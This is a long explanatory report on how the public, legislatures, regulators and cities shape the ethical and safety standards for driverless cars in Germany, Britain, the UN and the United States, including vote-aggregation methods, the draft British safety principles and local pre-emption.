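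The German cabinet then adopted an action plan to carry out the results, according to Traffic Technology Today. In 2021 the government submitted a bill on autonomous driving to the Bundestag, arguing that European approval rules assumed a human driver and did not adequately cover cars without one. Parliament passed it in May, and the law took effect on 28 July. It requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority, and bars the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when danger to them is unavoidable. It does not settle whether a car may hit one person to spare several.

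The German law thus forbids one of the strongest preferences the Moral Machine recorded. Awad and colleagues had warned that a government that gives children no special status must expect a backlash when a car kills one. The commission's fourteen appointed members had more effect on the law than millions of website visitors because a minister had asked them for rules that parliament could enact. The ban has a democratic basis, since voters can elect a parliament that repeals it, but this does not show that the commission heard from the people most exposed to the risk.

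### Turning votes into a decision rule

Some computer scientists wanted to use public opinion more directly. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that learned from the Moral Machine data and could pick an outcome in a new dilemma. They intended it as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car could not avoid and the law did not resolve.

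First, voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of numbers, or features, such as how many women, children or dogs would die and whether they were crossing legally. Second, the software estimates a set of weights for each voter and scores any outcome as a weighted sum of its features, much as a planner scores a path. The software assumes that voters are somewhat inconsistent. A voter is equally likely to pick either of two outcomes with the same score, but picks an outcome that scores one point higher about 84 per cent of the time. The software chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely. Third, it averages the weights of all the voters, which it can do in advance. Fourth, when a dilemma arises, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the highest.

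Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million comparisons to model the preferences of 1.3 million voters, then averaged the models. To check the averaging, they drew 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the system's choices with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging therefore changed few of the results, but the individual models may still have been wrong. Each had 23 weights estimated from only about 14 answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no way of checking what the voters would really have chosen.

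The researchers also proved that, once a single averaged model of this kind exists, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other ways of defining when one option beats another. The averaging has already resolved, in one particular way, the old difficulty that different voting rules can turn the same votes into different results.

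Suppose a city asks 100 people whether driverless cars should go faster past a row of houses. Sixty people who use the road would each gain 1 unit of benefit, and 40 who live beside it would each lose 3. In a vote, the change passes by 60 to 40. If the city adds up gains and losses, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, or an average of −0.6 per person, and the change fails. Both results are correct, but they differ because majority voting counts everyone's view equally, however much is at stake for them, while averaging lets a large loss to a few outweigh a small gain to many.

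If the 40 residents lost only 1.4 each, the total would be 60 − 56 = +4, and both the vote and the average would favour the faster cars, but a rule that protects whoever ends up worst off, like the Rawlsian term in the Munich planner, would still reject them. The result also depends on who is asked. Suppose the residents lose 3 each, but the survey misses 25 of them because they are children or do not use the internet. The total among the remaining 75 people is then 60 − 45 = +15, so the average favours the faster cars.

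Averaging also needs a common measure of how strongly people feel, and the scheme uses an odd one, the consistency of their answers. A voter who never wavers gets larger weights, and so more influence on the average, than one who hesitates, even if the hesitant voter lives on the street in question. Organised voting is another risk, since a taxi company could urge its customers to answer in its favour. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* leaves the problem of manipulation to future work.

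The method has worked better on a smaller scale. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that had to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the work. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. Choosing the voters is harder for a public road, where nearly everyone has a stake and the stakes differ so much.

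### Crash dilemmas and everyday driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that crash dilemmas are the wrong basis for the ethics of driverless cars. Their assumptions conflict, since the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose its victim. He also objected that they present a political problem as a moral one. Citizens who disagree about what is right still have to share the road, so they need a fair way of deciding together, which a survey about who should die does not provide.

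Himmelreich proposed looking at ordinary situations instead, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Each involves a small trade-off between safety and time, but a fleet repeats it on every trip. Most of Waymo's rides will involve decisions like these and no dilemma.

The Moral Machine's creators defend a modest use of their data in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They want policymakers to consider the answers alongside opinion polls and public comments, rather than have engineers code them into cars, because officials who claim to act in the public interest need some way of finding out what the public thinks. Public preferences could settle a question on which experts contradict themselves, as the German commission arguably did on whether the number of people harmed should matter. Officials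 who reject a preference would at least know what they had to explain. The creators also concede that dilemmas should not distract from how cars distribute risk in general.

This is a good answer to the fear of government by website, but three of the creators had also worked on Noothigattu and colleagues' system, which did use the data to automate decisions. It also does not answer Himmelreich's main objection, because a policymaker who must set a speed past parked cars learns nothing from votes on whether to spare athletes. Researchers could ask the public about everyday choices in the same way, with real probabilities and delays, such as how much delay to accept on a street with parked cars to prevent one serious injury. The problems of sampling, wording and aggregation would remain.

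### The British public dialogue of 2018

A survey records opinions people already hold, and many opinions about road safety are based on little information. In a British survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92 per cent of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023. On average, respondents guessed less than half the real number. Deliberative exercises try to address this by giving a small group of people time, information and access to experts before asking what they think.

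The British government commissioned a public dialogue on self-driving vehicles in 2018. More than 150 people in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes each attended three workshops between October and December, according to McCool's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (2019). They questioned engineers, academics and officials, and some rode in a self-driving pod or a highly automated car. Most were broadly positive. Participants kept asking whether the cars would be safe, whether everyone would have access to them, who would be in control, and how the country would manage the transition. After riding in a pod at 10 miles per hour, some decided that a driverless future was further away than they had assumed.

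Stilgoe, the University College London researcher who co-wrote *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, helped run the workshops and wrote afterwards that earlier studies had mostly treated people as potential consumers, while this one had treated them as citizens. Participants asked for government oversight and worried about becoming hostages to big technology companies. Stilgoe thought policymakers should treat the results as the start of a collaboration, not as an endorsement or a veto.

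In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) later criticised how governments and companies usually consult the public on this technology, without singling out the 2018 dialogue. In the usual model, people learn about driverless cars, come to accept them and then use them. Stilgoe and Cohen object that this treats the public as users rather than citizens, and assumes that the technology is already well defined. Based on two exercises they had worked on, they concluded that dialogue can change how officials see both the technology and the public, if the officials are open to it.

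Even so, parts of the 2018 exercise fit the model they criticise. The original plan included a question about the government's role in developing and deploying the technology. McCool records that the organisers "de-prioritised" it, after discussion with policy officials, to make time for shared ownership and ride-sharing. This shifted time from a question for citizens to one for customers, although the team noted views on government when they came up. Many participants thought automation was inevitable whatever the public said, but believed they should be able to influence how it happened.

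The 150 participants could only give advice. Britain later created a system of public authorisation in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but that law implements the recommendations of a separate four-year review by the two Law Commissions, so it is hard to say what the participants added. Survey evidence suggests that the public had more to offer than reactions to a finished product. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* reports open-ended survey answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States. Many respondents described relationships between the cars, other road users and the future that differ from those developers assume.

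### Explaining "careful and competent"

The 2024 Act requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and ministers must publish principles for applying that test. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops, with 84 participants in all, that the government commissioned to find out what the phrase means to people. The organisers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places: a city (Leicester), a smaller city with surrounding towns (Stirling) and a rural area (Acle in Norfolk).

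Separating the groups revealed a disagreement that a national average would have hidden. Most drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent. No non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and participants there described frequent crashes and impatient motorists. Statistics on deaths and injuries mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted drivers thought the figures were low for the amount of driving, while those who didn't thought they were high.

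The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. The figures come from 80-odd people who were not selected to represent the country. Many participants first found the phrase vague or took it to mean average driving, which most of them thought unacceptable. Support grew once the facilitators showed a chart that placed the benchmark well above the average driver. Participants therefore approved the department's explanation of the phrase more than the wording of the Act.

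Participants could not have rejected the wording, because Parliament had fixed it two years earlier, but they could comment on how to interpret it. None wanted companies to set the standard or judge whether they had met it. About two-fifths said the evidence of safety they would trust most was independent certification or audits, roughly twice as many as chose real-world casualty data. They wanted the principles to describe how a car should behave, for example around cyclists or on blind bends, and not only how many people it might injure.

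Participants were also demanding. When shown accounts of road incidents, they nearly always said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. A regulator that took this literally might block driverless cars that would have saved lives. The researchers recommended explaining that the aim is to minimise risk, since no standard can eliminate every crash.

DG Cities, one of the firms that ran the workshops, promised in *Start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles* that the findings would "directly inform" future policies and laws. The government released them on 17 June 2026, the same day it opened *Automated vehicles* (2026), its public consultation on the draft principles. Officials had the findings while they wrote the draft, but the public had no chance to read them and ask for changes before it was published.

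The workshops did reach people whom written consultation misses. The Department for Transport counted 65 organisations among the respondents to an earlier call for evidence. Seven were developers or manufacturers, nine were insurers and none was a disability group.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly or jury goes further than a workshop, because its members, usually chosen by lot, must agree on recommendations. In *The compromise of the machines*, Farmer argues for using one to settle the ethics of driverless cars. Farmer thinks owners should not choose their own car's morals because they cannot foresee the effects of their choice, so all cars should follow the same rules. But liberal democracies avoid imposing one moral outlook, usually by finding policies that people can support for different reasons. Farmer believes this kind of agreement is impossible for machine ethics, so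 society should at least build as much agreement as it can through deliberation.

The German law suggests that the problem is less severe than Farmer fears. A Catholic bishop and a car executive can both accept that a car must not weigh people by age, even if they disagree about why. It is harder to agree on a number, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and an assembly might help most there.

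Assemblies on automated mobility have had little power so far. The French organisation Missions Publiques held citizens' debates in several French cities in 2018 and later took the format abroad. CSPO's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a seminar where a research centre at Arizona State University discussed American and European deliberations, three weeks after Elaine Herzberg died in Arizona. These exercises advised governments and companies that had not committed to following the advice, or even to explaining why they did not.

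### Public rules for chatbots

AI companies have tried something similar for chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a small research model on a "constitution", or list of written principles, drawn from the most widely supported proposals. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people in several countries, and made some but not all of the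 changes those views implied.

These exercises changed a working system, which most surveys about driverless cars have not done. But the companies chose the questions, combined the answers and decided what to keep, and participants had no way to object if a later version dropped a principle.

The method also transfers poorly to machines in public places, for which some robot makers have begun to write constitutions. An engineer given a principle such as "be considerate to others" must still decide how many centimetres a delivery robot should leave beside a wheelchair. The people who meet the robot also live in particular towns. A wheelchair user in Milton Keynes would be one voice among thousands in a national sample, and most of the others will never have to get past the robot on a narrow pavement.

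## How do legislatures and regulators set the standard a driverless car must meet?

Public opinion binds a carmaker only once a legislature or regulator has turned it into a standard and somebody checks cars against that standard. Countries differ on when the check happens. Under type approval, which Britain and the European Union use, a government body examines each vehicle type before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some of them afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

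Type approval lets officials refuse a vehicle before it can hurt anyone, but it is slow; the Dutch authority spent more than 18 months on Tesla's supervised system. Self-certification is quicker, but it protects people only against the faults the standards cover. American standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. States test and license drivers separately, and no federal standard covers a car that does its own driving.

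### Three possible standards

Britain's route began with the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They spent four years reviewing automated vehicles and reported in January 2022. According to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, they had asked respondents to consider three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
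- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

Suppose a fleet has half as many serious crashes as human drivers, but every few million miles one of its cars drives into a parked fire engine in broad daylight. The fleet easily meets a standard based on the average driver, which allows bizarre mistakes as long as the total number of crashes is low. It fails a standard based on a careful driver, who would have seen the fire engine, because that standard counts each mistake whatever the total. It also fails the most demanding standard, never causing an accident, which even careful drivers occasionally fail to meet.

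Everyone who replied to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard, which left the choice to a politician who answers to Parliament. The government proposed a standard of "competent and careful" driving. In its consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported this and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

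### The test in the Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the minister must decide whether it passes the Act's "self-driving test". To pass, the car must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must be "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally".

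The Act requires the minister to set out in more detail what "safely" means in a statement of safety principles, which must have two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads must be safer with them than without them. Robotaxis that drove as well as careful and competent people would achieve the first aim, but if they drew their passengers from buses and trains, they would add traffic, and total casualties could rise.

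Parliament set a minimum standard and let ministers set a higher one. The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle, but this wording does not require the car to satisfy each one.

### The ten draft principles

The government collected evidence between June and September 2025. On 17 June 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood announced a draft of the principles to Parliament, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, and anyone could comment until 9 September. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

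1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

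The first of these includes speed limits, so read literally it would rule out the margin above the limit that Tesla offers its European drivers. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company could not easily rely on evidence that its cars outperformed drivers in Phoenix.

The minister could have set a standard above Parliament's minimum, but the draft requires only that the cars match careful and competent drivers. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that officials could measure. It added that a higher standard would go beyond the new international rules and so delay cars that might save lives. Some respondents had thought "careful and competent" too low for machines that never tire. Others warned that a higher standard would hold back developers,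 and one feared that very cautious cars would provoke aggression from human drivers. The department acknowledged a finding by DG Cities that a higher standard could significantly raise public support.

### Why the draft contains no number

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined because it expected too little driving in Britain to show whether a fleet had met the target, and it doubted the accuracy of some local police records. Collision figures also become available only after the minister has authorised the car.

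The statistical difficulty is real. If human drivers kill *r* people per mile, the probability that an equally dangerous fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone is about e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is safer, a regulator would want this probability to be below 0.05, which requires

n = 3 ÷ r

The American rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet in Britain would need to drive further because the death rate there is lower. The Waymo study that the department cites covers 56.7 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a regulator could compare injury rates sooner, but a small British fleet might still take years to drive enough miles.

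The draft therefore relies on behaviour that officials can watch in simulation, on a test track and on the road. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework, initially to judge applications for commercial pilots. The Dutch authority is considering a similar idea for lane-keeping systems. It would compare the car with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

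Companies mostly liked the approach. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade association techUK supported defining the standard by behaviours rather than numbers and asked officials to apply the principles flexibly. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, also supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wanted clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The missing definitions matter to the public too, because if the statement does not specify how much room "considerate" driving leaves a cyclist, officials and developers will decide this between themselves when each vehicle comes up for authorisation.

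### Risk to particular groups

The sixth principle bears most directly on who gains and who loses. Under it, cars should minimise risk to everyone, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This matters because total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Imagine that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. After driverless cars arrive, deaths in vehicles fall to 64 while deaths on foot rise to 26. The total has fallen by 10 per cent, which satisfies the Act's aim of safer roads overall, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 30 per cent.

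The principle would give a minister grounds to refuse such a car, but it is less clear whether it would do so if pedestrian deaths rose only from 20 to 21. The consultation paper states that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would forbid even that increase. The draft principle forbids only a "disproportionate" increase and does not say in proportion to what. A company could argue that a small rise in pedestrian deaths was proportionate to a large fall in deaths among everyone else. Removing "disproportionate" would bring the principle into line with the department's explanation, but a strict ban would be hard to enforce while deaths are so few that the number could change by chance.

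The law firm Stewarts raised related objections, according to Clinch and Chamberlayne. It wanted the rules to make cars take active steps to minimise risk, while the draft requires only that they "seek to" do so. It also thought that being "considerate around" vulnerable people was a weaker duty than careful and competent driving. MCIA, the motorcycle industry's trade body, argued that the technology still does not detect motorcycles and mopeds consistently, and asked for clear, enforceable technical requirements. A fleet with that fault could lower total casualties while endangering motorcyclists.

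### What the draft left out

The department considered and rejected separate principles on cyber security, on explainability (whether anyone can find out why the car acted as it did) and on driving without human monitoring, which it regarded as implicit. It also left out passenger wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons from incidents, because it thought other parts of the system would handle them better. For example, conditions on an authorisation could require updates, and the licence of a company running cars without a responsible person inside could cover passenger wellbeing.

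Clinch and Chamberlayne objected to leaving cyber security, data collection and monitoring out of the statement, which they considered crucial to safe operation. Placing these elsewhere is reasonable if the rest of the system exists, but respondents could not check that in September. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported on 24 September that the government had yet to publish its proposals for the wider framework, and techUK expected them around the turn of the year. Even techUK, which supported the narrow statement, asked for a public guide showing where the framework deals with each concern. Leaving out explainability is a serious omission if nothing replaces it, because a regulator that cannot learn why a car misjudged a crossing cannot tell whether the fault will recur.

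### From Parliament to the street

Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. It normally accepts or rejects such documents whole, so members who want a stronger sixth principle must persuade the minister to redraft it. After that, a car must pass type approval, which covers its technical safety, and then authorisation, which covers whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The government has yet to consult on how authorisation will work. Once cars are in use, a regulator will monitor their safety data and can impose penalties, and independent investigators will examine incidents. The minister must publish an annual report on how the fleet has performed, including against the principles.

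Members of the public can influence the statement through the consultation and their MPs, but they have much less influence over any single authorisation, which the minister decides. The annual report could be their most useful opportunity for influence, because it will give Parliament regular evidence for questioning a minister or demanding a new statement. Its value will depend on whether it separates casualties by group, as the sixth principle seems to require. Local taxi-licensing authorities must also consent to taxi-like services.

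No car has yet been authorised under this system. Passengers in London have been able to book rides in Wayve's self-driving cars through Uber since 3 September 2026, but a licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

### The United Nations rules

The international rules that influenced the British draft come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, which adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a maker must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, show that its tests and simulations are credible, monitor its cars in use, and record safety data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human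 driver. The rules set no single score, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes their core as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

The forum voted twice on identical texts because its members belong to different agreements, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explained. Under a 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The rules under the 1958 agreement are UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

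Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force within about a month. The secretary of the working party that drafted them told AFP they would take effect in January 2027, and the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more likely for the version under the 1958 agreement, because governments usually have about six months to object before new regulations under that agreement take effect.

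National officials vote on the rules in Geneva, in a forum that also includes carmakers and technology companies. A citizen who wants a different text must work through a national government, and a single government can rarely reopen what dozens have agreed. A government can decline to apply the regulation, but its carmakers then lose easy access to other markets. This pressure helped persuade British ministers not to set a higher standard, although Parliament had left them free to do so. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a final validation of the technology.

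Under Germany's 2021 law, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle and authorities in each state approve the area where it may run, so regional politicians have some influence over routes. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems based on the UN rules. Chinese ministries may invite comments on draft standards, but voters cannot remove the officials who decide.

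### American standards and the missing pedal

The American delegation supported the UN rules, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) points out that the rules have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts them through its own rulemaking. Existing federal standards assume a human driver, requiring a gear display that the driver can see, a windscreen defroster, and a brake that can be operated by hand or foot. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop such requirements for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

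Under NHTSA's brake proposal, a driverless car would still have to stop within the required distance. No standard covers whether its software applies the brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA calls "an independent question". Robotaxis with ordinary steering wheels and pedals can therefore carry passengers without federal approval of their driving, although a state may require a permit.

A company that wants to remove the controls before the standards change needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, already had one for demonstrations but could not charge for rides. In September 2025 Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. Before granting one, NHTSA generally has to find that it is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The law also limits how many vehicles an exemption covers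 and how long it lasts.

More than a hundred people and organisations commented on Zoox's request for an exemption. Covington lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organisations among the supporters, and trade unions and some individuals among the critics. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026), it was the first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis built without standard controls. The public had a formal opportunity to object before Zoox could charge for rides, an opportunity that federal rules never required from companies whose cars keep their pedals.

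The previous administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary scheme for overseeing driverless cars. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, noting that industry comments suggested few companies would join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

### A planned federal driving test

On 3 September the U.S. Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles covering 2026 to 2030. The department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists the strategy's objectives as safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and travel between states, and promises the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency. The strategy also commits the department to seeking recognition abroad for American self-certification, which will be an obstacle in most other large markets because they prefer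 approval in advance. Mondaq noted that the strategy is not binding.

The competency standard could change the American system most. In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" and devise tests for them (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). He wanted objective standards so that a manufacturer could "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complied. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

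Self-certification requires a definite standard, because a company cannot honestly certify that its car is "considerate". But if a published test has fixed speeds and distances, engineers can prepare for exactly those conditions, and a car that passes could still fail on a street that the test left out. The British draft can cover unforeseen situations but gives officials wide discretion. Secretly varying the test scenarios would make preparation harder, though companies would then complain that they could not know whether they complied.

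Rulemaking gives the American public its best chance to influence a federal driving standard. NHTSA intends to ask for comments before it drafts a rule, and would normally have to publish the draft for another round of comments. It must answer significant objections, and a court can strike down a rule that ignores them. Anyone can comment, but carmakers can pay engineers and lawyers to write detailed submissions, and most pedestrians have no such help. A presidential order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one, so issuing a driving standard may require removing many existing requirements.

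### Congress and the SELF DRIVE bill

Congress could order NHTSA to write such a standard. The SELF DRIVE bill would do so, and would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of driverless cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also let developers remove manual controls and would restrict state and local rules.

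A House subcommittee sent the SELF DRIVE Act to its full committee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and one of the bill's two original sponsors, voted against it and withdrew her sponsorship, though she expected an eventual agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June, the committee still had no consensus, and its separate car-safety bill contained no major provisions on driverless cars (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

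Driverless lorries came closer than cars to having a federal standard. A House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill requiring their makers to show through a safety case that they are at least as safe as vehicles with human drivers. The leaders of the car-safety committee hoped to attach SELF DRIVE to the same bill. The full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Until Congress acts, the competency standard will depend on an agency whose leaders the president appoints, and a later president could abandon the standard.

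### How safe is safe enough?

Suppose Congress or a minister could set the standard as a single number, the percentage by which a driverless car must be safer than the average human driver. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of admitting the cars in the United States once they were 10 per cent safer, or waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The model used a range of assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Over about 15 years, early admission saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions. Over about 30 years it did so under all of them, and the largest difference was more than half a million lives.

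About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In a simplified example, driverless cars that did a tenth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). If regulators instead waited five years for cars that were 75 per cent safer, 2,000 more people would die in the meantime. Waiting would never make up for those deaths if the better cars arrived at the same time whether or not regulators waited.

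Much of the argument depends on that condition. At 75 per cent, the cars would save 3,000 lives a year. If a few terrible crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by a single year, the delay would lose more lives than early admission had saved. Early admission could also bring the better cars sooner, since cars may improve faster with more practice on real roads. The model also assumes that the safety figure is known, whereas a regulator deciding whether a new fleet is 10 per cent safer would probably not have enough miles of driving data to tell. And it counts only total deaths, leaving out injuries and who dies, so the imagined city where pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 26 would count as a success.

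One reply to RAND is that people who have not agreed to a risk deserve a higher standard than people who have. A robotaxi passenger chooses to ride, but a pedestrian on the same street did not choose to share it with the software. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than imposed ones. According to a written submission on driverless cars published by the UK Parliament, people who walk and cycle already bear a disproportionate share of road danger, and the imbalance between those who cause danger and those who face it is a significant obstacle to more walking and cycling.

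Human drivers also impose risks on people without their consent. If a driverless car replaces a tired or drunk driver and is less likely to hit anyone, keeping it off the road leaves pedestrians in more danger. The argument for requiring consent is much stronger when the cars raise the risk to one group or add traffic instead of replacing human drivers. It is also stronger when there is little evidence about the cars' safety, because the company earns money from early deployment while strangers bear the harm from its mistakes.

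A legislature could accept much of RAND's case and still protect those strangers. It could admit cars if the company proves that they are modestly safer overall and that no group becomes less safe. The second requirement would lead to more deaths whenever it kept out a fleet that would have saved many passengers but killed a few more pedestrians.

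## Can a city or a state say no?

A national standard can establish that a driverless car is safe enough to sell, but not whether a particular city wants 800 of them, where they may stop for passengers, or who moves them out of a fire engine's way. In 2026, the London Assembly and councils in Minneapolis, Washington and San Diego took up these questions, but their powers to act on them differed greatly.

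### Who regulates what

In *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicle design and equipment, states license drivers, and states and cities regulate what happens on the road. Cities also manage the kerb and often issue permits to businesses that use the street.

The division between federal and state authority works because a car and its driver are separate. Federal regulators deal with faulty brakes, and a state can take away the licence of a driver who brakes too late. A robotaxi's software is both equipment and driver. Suppose a city orders robotaxis to keep out of the streets around a parade. The city would call this a traffic rule. The company could argue that the order requires different software and is therefore a federal matter, even though no federal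 rule deals with parades. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) described the result as a "free-for-all" across every level of government.

A 1966 federal vehicle safety law bars states from keeping their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard yet covers automated driving, so states are free to act. The driving-competency standard that NHTSA is planning could take powers away from them even if Congress passes no new law.

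### Pre-emption

Congress can bar the states from making their own rules on a matter, and a state can do the same to its cities. This is called pre-emption. As of about June 2023, 17 states pre-empted local authority over automated vehicles, including Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Colorado, according to a table reproduced by Buckley and colleagues.

That count is old and understates how many cities lack the power to refuse. It omits California, where the DMV and the CPUC issue the permits and cities cannot approve, deny or tailor a service. It also omits Georgia, although Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* cites that state's pre-emption laws as an obstacle to accessible robotaxis in Atlanta. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), concluded that city officials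 have "few—if any—tools" to steer the companies.

Denver has almost no control over driverless cars. Officials told a council committee in November 2026 that the city cannot issue permits or demand data, because Colorado declared automated driving a matter of statewide concern in 2017. According to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, Waymo got its permit from a state commission that had no application form for autonomous vehicles and classed them as "luxury limousines". Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box.

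The city can still enforce traffic and parking law. It also has to deal with the consequences of incidents like the one in which a car mistook a moved road-closure sign for the edge of the road and drove into a farmers' market. But police presented a good safety record. They had responded to four minor crashes, none of which was Waymo's fault.

### State legislatures in 2026

States have refused driverless cars more often than cities have, mostly by not passing a law. By May 2026, bills to expand the use of driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* (2026) credited the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, with helping to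 defeat bills in six states.

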